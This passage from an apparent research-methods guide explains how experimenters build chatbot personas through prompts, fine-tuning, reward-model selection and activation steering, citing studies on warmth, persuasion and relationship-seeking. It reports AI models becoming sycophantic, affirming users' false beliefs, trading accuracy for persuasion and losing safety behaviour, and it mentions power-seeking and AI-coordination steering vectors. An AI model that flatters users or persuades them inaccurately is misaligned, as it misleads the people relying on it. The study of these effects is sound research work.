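Unlike the other two groups, the persona group chose their chatbot. They read five profiles, decided which suited them and then talked with the partner they had picked. Any of these steps could make a chatbot feel more relevant. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that choosing may have inflated the persona's apparent effect, but in their appendix they attribute the whole advantage to the persona and say the design isolates its contribution. The acknowledgement is sounder, because no group received a persona without choosing it.

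It would help to add that condition, in which the system would generate five personas as before but show the participant only one, picked at random. Comparing this group with the no-persona group would give the effect of receiving a tailored persona. Comparing it with the group that chose would give the combined effect of choosing and of getting a better match. To separate those two effects, the researchers could let another group choose among profiles that differ only in name and picture and all lead to the same chatbot.

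After assigning 70 people to each group, the researchers also excluded anyone who failed an attention check or whose conversation strayed from the stated concern, which left 54, 59 and 57 people in the analysis. A persona can influence whether a conversation strays, so excluding people for straying may have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

### Connecting the prompts to a survey

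Most participants in these experiments answer questions on a survey platform, which has to send each of them to the right chatbot. In Simple Chat, a survey add-on by Bermudez Schettino and colleagues, each prompt has its own identification code. The survey assigns the participant to a condition and puts the matching code in the chat window's web address, and Simple Chat applies the prompt without displaying it. The survey can also send a new prompt just before the chat starts, so the instructions can include something the participant just wrote. Afterwards, researchers download the conversations and match them to the survey answers by participant number.

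The web address also contains a label for the experiment or condition. Participants might see it, so "group B" is a better label than "flattery".

Such software can also introduce differences. Simple Chat displays replies at 20 milliseconds per character, and in a test by its developers, a complete reply typically took 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear. If the flattering chatbot's replies were 250 characters longer, its users would wait 5 more seconds per reply. Researchers who run their own copy can shorten or remove the animation. They can also limit the number of turns, which keeps conversations comparable and leaves less time for drift.

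Garvey and Blanchard's toolkit, LUCID, also lets researchers randomize conditions, save transcripts, and use manipulations that continue during the conversation. *Dyadic* (2026) describes a platform for text and voice conversations that can show survey questions beside the chat at fixed intervals, such as every 60 seconds. Repeated ratings could reveal whether people's views stop changing when the persona fades, although the interruptions might affect the conversation.

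## How is a persona built by fine-tuning or by selecting responses?

A prompted persona lasts only as long as the model keeps following its instructions. Researchers can instead fine-tune the model to build the trait into its weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged, have the model write several replies at each turn, and send the participant only the one that scores best on the quality the experiment requires.

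### Training on example replies

Supervised fine-tuning starts from conversations in which the replies already show the trait. The invented team could collect 1,500 ordinary chatbot conversations and have a language model rewrite each reply to praise the user while keeping its content. The team could then train its own model to reproduce the rewritten replies.

Training works through each reply one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. The model computes a probability for the token that comes next in the example, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise it. Formally, training looks for weights θ that minimize

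L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far, yₜ is the token at position t in the example reply, and the sum runs over all N reply tokens in the training set. If the model assigns the opening word "Wonderful" a probability of 0.02, that token adds −ln 0.02, or 3.9, to the sum. After training raises the probability to 0.2, the token adds 1.6.

The model learns whatever the example replies have in common, because the training formula has no term for praise specifically. If the rewritten replies are also shorter or vaguer than the originals, the model learns to write that way too.

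An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. After too few epochs the trait is weak, and after too many the model starts to memorize the examples and may lose other abilities. The team therefore saves copies of the model during training, tests each on conversations left out of training, and keeps the earliest copy that flatters enough.

Adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of computer memory. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each table of weights W and trains a small correction to it, so that the model uses W + (α/r)BA. The constant α scales the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 8, the two narrow tables B and A hold about 65,500 numbers in total, or 0.4% as many.

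### Warm models that make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used this method to build warm versions of five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations donated by users. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers included refusals in the sample so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests after training. Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its fine-tuned copy from the second epoch.

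Ibrahim and colleagues tested both versions on questions with known answers, not in conversations with participants. The questions covered general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. To some questions they added a sentence expressing a feeling or a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. They used GPT-4o to mark the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of the marks.

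| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These averages come from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. Ibrahim and colleagues summarize the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points. That is more than the average for plain questions and seems to describe the combinations of model and message that were worse affected. They also report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example involving a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model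 explained that he killed himself in Berlin, while the warm model replied that many people believe he escaped, and cited declassified documents in support.

### Was it the warmth or the training?

Fine-tuning might damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, at 734 characters compared with 877, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors on plain questions only from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

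The researchers then trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Finally, they took the original versions of those three models and asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of fine-tuning them. Accuracy fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training for warmth. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B, came when the user had stated a false belief.

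The cold models are good evidence that training on these conversations need not make a model less accurate. But a direct, concise style may itself help a model contradict people, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train cold versions of the two smaller models, Llama-8B and Mistral-Small.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control that the earlier study lacked. They trained each of three small models twice on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Three of their tests, on general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine, used the same question sets as Ibrahim and colleagues. Averaged across those three tests, the published changes in accuracy are as follows.

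| Model | Change after training on the original replies (points) | Change after training on warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −9.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | −6.3 | −5.9 |

Training on unaltered replies lowered test scores as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm replies lowered scores on the same three tests by only about half a point.

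This result weakens the case against warmth, at least for small models, but doesn't settle it. A language model had rewritten the warm replies but not the originals, and the rewriting may have improved the warm replies in other ways, hiding any harm from warmth. The 4,803 examples came partly from the training portions of the test sets, so the models had trained on questions similar to those in the tests. The sycophancy test could barely show harm, because the models gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before any training. Shi and colleagues also did not repeat the test in which users stated false beliefs, where Ibrahim and colleagues found some of their largest effects.

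Researchers also need to check each model separately for changes in refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues found none, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary warmth training weakened safety behaviour in open models.

### What this means for an experiment with people

Suppose a team fine-tunes a chatbot to be warm, randomly assigns people to use either it or the default model, and finds that those who used the warm one end up surer of their opinions. The warmth itself may have caused this, but so may hearing more false statements or having more of their own mistakes confirmed, and random assignment can't separate these explanations.

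The default model is also a poor comparator here because it has had no extra training. A better comparator is a copy of that model trained for as long on the same conversations, with replies that the same language model has rewritten in a plain style. Both chatbots then have any side effects of the conversations, rewriting and training that don't depend on the style of the replies.

The team should test both versions for accuracy before recruiting anyone, using messages like those participants will send. Standard tests missed most of the accuracy problem in Ibrahim and colleagues' models, which were least accurate when users were sad or mistaken. Replies about a quarrel can't be scored as right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues also found early evidence that warm models side with users too readily when giving personal advice.

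Warmth is hard to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked it during training with an automatic score based on whether a text is more likely to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues had people rate single replies for empathy, and used the ratings to work out which of two replies to the same question was more empathetic. The automatic score matched that ordering in only 31% of pairs, compared with about 80% for the best language model they tried as a judge. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and human raters did confirm that Ibrahim and colleagues' trained models came across as warmer. But a team that relied on the automatic score alone could pick the wrong version of its model.

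### Training on conversations that worked

Researchers can also collect conversations that had the desired effect on people, instead of writing examples of a trait. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tried this with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. The researchers first gave both models the same general training in conversation. They then tested each model in four versions: with no further changes, with fine-tuning for persuasion, with selection of replies, and with both.

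To fine-tune the models, the researchers selected the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. They predicted each participant's final attitude from the participant's starting attitude, the issue, and personal characteristics such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the models on 9,270 of them for three epochs.

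Fine-tuning raised persuasion by 0.26 points on a baseline of 7.3, but the increase was not statistically significant. It did change the models, raising the share of their claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points.

The result was probably weak partly because people move further than predicted for many reasons unrelated to what the AI wrote. If the gaps between actual and predicted movement followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 points (an invented value), people in the top quarter of conversations would move about 20 points further than predicted on average. If differences in the AI's replies accounted for 2% of the variance in those gaps (also invented), only 2% of the 20 points, or 0.4 points, would reflect better replies. The rest would come from open-minded participants and chance, neither of which a model can learn to imitate.

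### Choosing the best of twelve replies

Selection uses one model to write replies and another, called a reward model, to score them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made their reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations. They cut each conversation off at successive points and trained the model to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the participant's attitude would eventually move. To keep the model from overfitting to this task, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next message and how much the participant would enjoy the conversation.

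During the experiment, each turn went as follows:

1. The participant sent a message.
2. The writing model produced 12 candidate replies (20 in a later experiment).
3. The reward model predicted the change in attitude that each would lead to.
4. The software sent the participant the reply with the highest prediction.

On the two Llama models, selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points. Combining it with fine-tuning did not increase persuasion significantly beyond the sum of the two effects. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the smaller Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

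The gains on models from leading companies, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, were smaller. Selection made no detectable difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on a baseline of 9.8.

A simple formula helps to explain the difference. If candidates vary along a bell curve, picking the highest-scoring of k replies improves the average reply by

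gain = cₖ × ρ × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the candidates, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true persuasiveness, and cₖ is how far the best of k random draws typically lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For 12 candidates cₖ is 1.63, and for 20 it is 1.87. Going from 12 to 20 therefore increases the gain by only about 15%, while halving σ halves it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that the leading companies' models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

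Selection also led the Llama models to make 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained to score replies by how much they would change attitudes, so researchers have to work out afterwards what kind of reply scored highly. That suits a study of how persuasive an AI can become. The invented team wants to study flattery, so its scoring model should rate candidates for praise instead of predicted attitude change. The team could also discard candidates that are unusually long or leave out the friend's side of the quarrel.

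### Choosing between the methods

A fine-tuned persona needs no long prompt, and it has no written instruction that a participant's request could displace. It should therefore drift less, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested replies to single messages, so their results can't confirm this. They also limited training examples for the open models to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. A ten-minute chat can easily run longer than that, so a team should check that the trait lasts until the end of the chat.

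Fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a company willing to do the training. For GPT-4o, Ibrahim and colleagues had to use OpenAI's service, which doesn't disclose the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and lets customers change only a multiplier on it. They set the multiplier to 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was unstable at higher settings. The two versions therefore differ in this multiplier as well as in style. Selecting responses requires only the model's replies, so Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues could use it with models they couldn't fine-tune.

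Relying on a company also makes a study hard to repeat. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop accepting training jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. Eight days later, it will shut down the version of GPT-4o that Ibrahim and colleagues used, along with every model fine-tuned from it. The reward model in the persuasion experiments was also a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Microsoft has extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for existing customers of its Foundry service (davevoutila, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, Microsoft blog, 2026), but that is of little use to a new team. With an open model, researchers can archive and share the exact weights.

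Selection requires generating and scoring a dozen replies every turn, and training a reward model to predict attitude change requires thousands of earlier conversations.

Both methods give only coarse control over the dose, or how strongly a trait is applied. Ibrahim and colleagues' models gained most of their warmth within the first two epochs, so a team wanting a mildly warm version would have to use a copy saved partway through training, which may also differ in accuracy. With selection, the team can vary the number of candidates, but each added candidate has less effect than the last. Going from one candidate to four raises cₖ from 0 to 1.03, and going from four to 20 adds only 0.84.

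## How is a persona built by steering a model's internal activity?

With steering, researchers control the strength of a trait, such as warmth, through a single number that they can set to any value. Halving a persona's warmth is hard with fine-tuning or response selection. With steering, researchers can halve the number, but they still have to check whether this halves the warmth.

### Adding a direction to the activations

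Kirk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 80 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, called activations. Each layer performs calculations on the list and adds the results to it. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

Steering changes the list partway through. If h is a token's list of activations at one layer and v is a steering vector of the same length, the software replaces h with

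h′ = h + λv

where the multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with h = (3, 1) and v = (−1, 2). A dose of 0.5 would turn h into (2.5, 2), and a dose of −1 would turn it into (4, −1). The later layers carry on from the altered list, so the change can affect every word the model goes on to write.

Each list is a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions, and v is an arrow in that space. Steering works to the extent that a trait such as warmth corresponds to a single direction, so that moving the point in that direction makes replies warmer whatever the topic. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the features for which researchers have found a direction. Braun also argues that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents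 a behaviour.

### Finding the direction by subtraction

The simplest way to find v is to compare activations with and without the trait. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for an opposing prompt, using pairs such as "love" and "hate". But any two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the trait. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over many pairs of examples, so that these unrelated differences would tend to cancel out.

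In 2025, researchers extended this approach to character traits and called the results persona vectors. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, followed these steps for traits such as empathy:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote five pairs of system prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked for deep understanding and compassion, and the other told the model to dismiss the person's emotions as irrelevant.
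2. Claude also wrote 40 questions that would bring out the trait, such as how to support a friend who has just lost a job.
3. Llama-3.2-3B answered each question under each of the ten prompts, producing 400 replies.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies for empathy from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those above 50 from the empathetic prompts and those below 50 from the unempathetic ones.
5. They averaged the activations in each group and subtracted the unempathetic average from the empathetic one.

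Karny and colleagues used their vectors to predict a chatbot's character from its system prompt, but researchers can also steer a model by adding such a vector to its activations.

An average difference shows what the activations look like when the trait is present, but adding it may not produce the trait. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, using a wealth-seeking vector that had been extracted from multiple-choice questions with the answers already filled in. They gave Llama 2 a question about secretly keeping buried gold, filled in the answer in favour of keeping it, added the vector, and let the model continue. Its continuation advised against claiming the gold. Persona vectors should have this problem less, because they come from replies the model generated itself.

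### Learning the direction from pairs of replies

Cao and colleagues proposed bidirectional preference optimization, which adjusts v directly until adding it changes what the model is likely to write. Kirk and colleagues used this method to build their relationship-seeking persona.

The researchers defined relationship-seeking as a set of behaviours. Some are human-like cues, such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Others build a relationship, such as gradually revealing more about oneself and showing an interest in the user. Three language models then used 240 versions of the instructions to write 5,510 test cases, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. A fourth model rated the cases for correctness, relevance to the trait and realism, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored at least 7 out of 10.

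Many cases were conversations with several turns. For each of the model's turns, the researchers created two training examples, one following a history of relationship-seeking replies and the other following a history of relationship-avoiding replies. They did this so that the vector would work regardless of what the model had written earlier. The process produced 16,141 examples, and the researchers set aside 245 of them for testing.

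Training starts with a vector of zeros and looks for the v that minimizes

loss = −average of log σ( dβ [ log(P_dv(r_T) / P₀(r_T)) − log(P_dv(r_O) / P₀(r_O)) ] )

The terms have the following meanings:

- r_T is the relationship-seeking reply to a conversation, and r_O is the relationship-avoiding reply to the same conversation.
- P₀ is the probability that the default model gives to a whole reply, and P_dv is the probability after the software adds dv to the activations. Each ratio therefore measures how much more likely the vector has made that reply.
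- d is +1 or −1, chosen at random. When it is −1, the software subtracts the vector, and training rewards it for making the relationship-avoiding reply more likely.
- β, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model can depart from the default. With a smaller β, training keeps rewarding larger departures.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

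Suppose d is +1 and the current vector makes the relationship-seeking reply 20 times as likely and the relationship-avoiding reply one-fifth as likely. The term in square brackets is ln 20 − ln 0.2, or about 4.6. Multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.46, applying σ gives 0.61, and the loss is −ln 0.61, or 0.49. A vector of zeros would have left both ratios at 1 and the loss at 0.69, so training favours the current vector. Training changes only the numbers in v.

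Because d is always +1 or −1, training only adds or subtracts one full copy of the vector. Researchers therefore have to test afterward whether λ = 0.5 produces a moderate version of the trait.

### Choosing a layer

The formula doesn't determine which layer should receive the vector. Kirk and colleagues trained vectors at nine layers of Llama-3.1-70B and seven layers of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and saved each one after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data. This gave them 48 candidate vectors.

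The researchers first tried doses from −20 to +20 and used automatic measures to find where the text became incoherent. The usable range was about −2 to +2. Within that range, GPT-4o graded replies to the 245 test items for relationship-seeking and coherence. It also compared replies at different doses to judge which was more relationship-seeking.

A good vector should change the trait steeply as the dose rises without affecting coherence. The researchers discarded any candidate that another beat on both counts, then weighted the two goals equally to choose the best of the rest. They selected a vector for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, saved after ten passes. Middle layers generally worked best, perhaps because early layers handle simple features of the text and late layers are already close to producing the next word.

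### Was steering better than prompting?

Kirk and colleagues compared the steered Llama with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they prompted with written instructions for the same number of levels of relationship-seeking. On a ten-point scale, the steered model's score rose by 2.39 points per unit of λ, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude per equivalent step. Raising λ from −1 to +1 therefore raised the steered model's score by about 4.8 points. The steered model scored about 0.2 points lower on coherence than the prompted models.

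The steeper slope is useful to an experimenter, but it is weak evidence that steering is generally the better method. More extreme instructions at each end would have steepened the prompted models' slopes. Steering and prompting were also tested on different models, so the models themselves may explain part of the difference. And Kirk and colleagues had selected their vector using the same 245 items, which gave it an advantage.

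The steered model's persona was also more stable when users asked it to change. In simulated conversations, a user asked partway through for a different style, such as talking like a close friend or acting more like a tool, and the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points on average. Requests to be less relationship-seeking lowered the prompted models' scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points, nearly erasing the persona. The default Llama's score moved by 4.2 points, so the stability came from the vector and not from the underlying model.

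However, this test used λ = ±1.5, and participants in the main experiments never received a dose stronger than ±1. A weaker dose is easier for a user's request to override, so a participant who asked the chatbot to be less friendly at λ = 0.5 may well have succeeded. Kirk and colleagues based their main comparisons on the positive and negative doses because they had less confidence that the default version would stay constant.

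Other steering vectors have proved much easier to override. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards traits such as extraversion. They had the model play 406 fictional characters and used regression to find the directions that best predicted the characters' personality scores. The vectors changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but they had little influence on free conversation, and extra context in the prompt easily overrode them. This may be partly because Frising and Balcells looked for directions that predicted a trait, while Kirk and colleagues trained theirs to change whole replies. A team should therefore test its own vector, at the doses it plans to use, with messages that push against the persona.

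Kirk and colleagues also ran 12 standard benchmarks. Between λ = −1 and +1, scores stayed between 80.2% and 82.0% on a general knowledge test and between 89.4% and 94.2% on school mathematics. The losses were larger at ±1.5. These results make it unlikely that the strongest personas simply made the model less capable, but standard tests can miss problems, as they did with Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models.

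### Checking the doses with people

Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 participants before the main experiments, because a language model's grades can't measure how the doses feel to a person. Each participant read three prepared conversations in random order: one from the default model, one with a negative dose and one with a positive dose. They then chatted freely with the model at a random dose between −1.5 and +1.5.

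After every conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on six scales for the trait, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and on three scales for coherence. They also ranked sets of four replies to the same message, and ranked four versions of the AI after talking to them side by side.

Perceived relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with the dose, while coherence showed no significant linear trend between −1 and +1. The researchers noticed possible problems at ±1.5, so they used only −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 in the main experiments.

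Participants perceived the trait as increasing in a straight line with the dose, including between 0.5 and 1, so a bend in how much they like the AI more probably comes from their reaction to the trait. If they had perceived no difference between 0.5 and 1, a flat response between those doses would only have shown that the persona had stopped getting stronger.

### What happened at each dose

In their month-long experiment, Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each of the five doses. They mainly compared everyone on a positive dose with everyone on a negative one. To see how each outcome changed across the doses, they also fitted curves with terms for λ, λ² and λ³, which allow for nonlinear changes.

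| Outcome | Positive doses minus negative doses | Pattern across the doses |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | Highest at a moderate positive dose |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.4 points | Highest at a moderate positive dose |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 points (not significant) | No clear advantage for either side |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points | Highest at a moderate positive dose |
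| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 points | Highest at a moderate positive dose |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points | Highest at a moderate positive dose |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points | Highest at a moderate positive dose |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.9 points | Steady rise with the dose |

The moderate dose was λ = 0.5. Five doses are too few to locate the peak precisely, but several outcomes dropped between 0.5 and 1, so attachment does not keep increasing as this persona becomes more relationship-seeking.

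Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They think an AI that claims lived experiences or displays a lot of emotion may put people off. The calibration study counts against another explanation, that the model wrote badly when steered strongly. But the study doesn't show which of the traits people disliked, because the vector strengthens them all at once.

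Relationship-seeking AI had little effect on wellbeing over the month compared with relationship-avoiding AI. Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between the two kinds of AI was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13), so a sizeable average benefit or harm within a month is unlikely. People felt about 3 points more positive straight after talking to the relationship-seeking versions, but this effect shrank as the sessions went on.

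These differences are all between opposite personas, so they can't show whether warmth attracted people or coldness repelled them. Only the curves can help show this, because they include the default.

### Why two groups would miss the peak

Suppose the true average ratings of how much people like an AI are as follows (all invented values).

| Dose (λ) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
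| Average rating | 55 | 57 | 62 | 65 | 61 |

A team that compares doses of −1 and +1 finds that the trait makes the AI 6 points more likeable. A team that compares the default with +1 finds that it makes the AI 1 point less likeable, and one that compares the default with +0.5 finds a gain of 3 points. All three results are correct, but each team has only two points on the curve and can't tell that the curve bends. Comparing the two positive doses, pooled, with the two negative doses, pooled, gives a difference of 7 points and also hides the peak.

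Something similar happened in the experiment itself. At the end of the month, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The rate was highest for moderately relationship-seeking versions but was also raised at λ = −1. As a result, it did not differ significantly between the pooled positive and pooled negative doses, although it did vary with the dose.

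Kirk and colleagues suggest that people at the cold end may have said goodbye out of curiosity about how such a formal system would respond. Of those who said goodbye at λ = −1, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

A team that can run only two groups should choose its dose deliberately. In this experiment, a milder persona produced more attachment than the strongest one that still wrote coherently, so a team that chose the strongest to improve its chance of finding an effect would have understated that attachment. Using more doses leaves fewer participants at each one, which reduces precision. Fitting a curve to all participants' data recovers some of that precision if the chosen type of curve suits the data.

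### What a steering vector depends on

Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies generally don't give to users of closed models, so outside researchers need a model with open weights and the computers to run it. Llama-3.1-70B was released in July 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems of their time. People might respond differently to a more capable model steered to the same degree of relationship-seeking. Whether the degrees of relationship-seeking produced by steering match those of released products is a separate question.

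The vector also depends on its training pairs and, like a fine-tuned model, can pick up incidental features of them, such as extra questions or exclamation marks in the relationship-seeking replies. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of training prompt and found that the vectors pointed in different directions, although they worked about equally well overall. As with system prompts, a claim about the trait in general would therefore be safer if it were tested with several independently built vectors.

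Steering that works on average can also fail on individual messages. Braun cites earlier work in which steering had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. In Braun's tests on 36 sets of questions, steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. A team can check this agreement before recruiting participants.

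A dose of 1 doesn't have a fixed meaning either. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that the same multiplier can move one trait about twice as far as another. For their power-seeking vector, the effect flattened out below about −0.6, peaked around +0.5 and then fell. They suggest finding the range over which each vector works and rescaling it to run from −1 to +1. Without calibration of this kind, a study can't compare equal doses of warmth and flattery.

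### Traits that move together

Even a well-calibrated vector can change traits it wasn't meant to change. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, moving the activations λ along one also moves them cλ along the other. Ogasawara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the directions for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AIs, so moving the activations along either direction also moves them most of that distance along the other.

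The researchers found that warmth and sycophancy were similarly entangled in Llama 2. Before steering, the model preferred the sycophantic answer to 85% of multiple-choice questions about sycophancy and the warm answer to 61.5% of those about warmth. Steering against sycophancy lowered sycophantic answers to 46%, but also lowered warm answers to 26.5%. Adding the warmth vector as well raised warm answers only to 30%. When the researchers transformed the activations so that the two directions became separate axes, warm answers reached 42% to 43%, still well below the original 61.5%.

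A team could subtract from one vector the part that it shares with the other, but with a cosine similarity of 0.87, only √(1 − 0.87²), or about 49%, of the vector's length would remain. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all its personality directions independent substantially weakened steering, so it separated only pairs with a similarity above 0.5.

Overlapping trait vectors don't always produce large side effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, yet steering towards nervousness raised carelessness only 18% as much as it raised nervousness. The overlap alone doesn't predict how much the second trait will change, so researchers have to measure that trait in the model's replies.

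Kirk and colleagues measured this for sycophancy. As they raised the steering strength λ from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's average score on sycophancy tests rose steadily from 36.9% to 88.6%. Participants received a narrower range of λ, so the versions they talked to differed less in sycophancy. Even so, people with the warmer versions were probably also talking to an AI that agreed with them more, and some of the attachment in the experiment may have come from that agreement.

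## What else changes along with the persona?

As Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot warmer, it also became more sycophantic. A persona may also change how long replies are, how smoothly they read, how quickly they arrive, and how many facts they contain. Any of these changes can affect people, whether or not the intended trait does.

### Splitting the difference between two chatbots

*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) formalizes the problem. The text a participant reads has an intended feature T, which is 1 if the text is flattering and 0 if it isn't, and other features U that also affect the outcome, such as length. Let Y(T, U) be the average outcome among people who read a text with those features. The effect of flattery itself is Y(1, U) − Y(0, U), where T changes and U stays the same.

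An experiment with two chatbots makes a different comparison. If U₁ stands for the other features of the flattering chatbot's text and U₀ for those of the plain chatbot's text, the difference between the groups is

Y(1, U₁) − Y(0, U₀) = [Y(1, U₁) − Y(0, U₁)] + [Y(0, U₁) − Y(0, U₀)]

The first bracket is the effect of flattery with everything else held constant. The second is the effect of everything else that changed. Random assignment gives an unbiased estimate of the total but can't show how much of it comes from each.

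In the invented study, certainty rose by 5 points with the flattering chatbot and 2 with the plain one. Suppose the flattering chatbot wrote 1,000 words per conversation and the plain one 400. The 3-point difference could come from length alone, if every 100 words from either chatbot add 0.5 points because people spend longer dwelling on the quarrel. It could also come from praise alone.

| Chatbot | Words | Rise if only length matters | Rise if only praise matters |
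|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, short | 400 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain, long | 1,000 | 5 | 2 |
| Flattering, short | 400 | 2 | 5 |
| Flattering, long | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

The team tested only the chatbots in the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same results. To tell the explanations apart, it would need to test a chatbot from one of the middle rows.

Some differences come from how the team ran the study. Lin's *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) lists several that can mislead researchers, including unequal prompt lengths, different temperature settings and unannounced model updates between rounds of data collection. A team can avoid the last two by running both chatbots over the same period with the same settings. Lin also warns that a model may infer unstated details from a single cue, and that spelling those details out can make them unnaturally prominent. For example, if both prompts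 include an instruction to mention the friend's point of view, both chatbots may dwell on it more than an ordinary chatbot would.

### Confounding feature or part of how the trait works?

Suppose praise puts people at ease, so they say more about the quarrel, and talking it through makes them more sure of themselves. Praise then works partly by making the conversation longer. If the team forced all conversations to the same length, it would remove this part of the effect and could underestimate how much a flattering chatbot influences people.

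Now suppose the flattering chatbot writes more only because the wording of its prompt leads it to elaborate. Another equally flattering prompt might not have this effect, so the extra length is a confounding feature.

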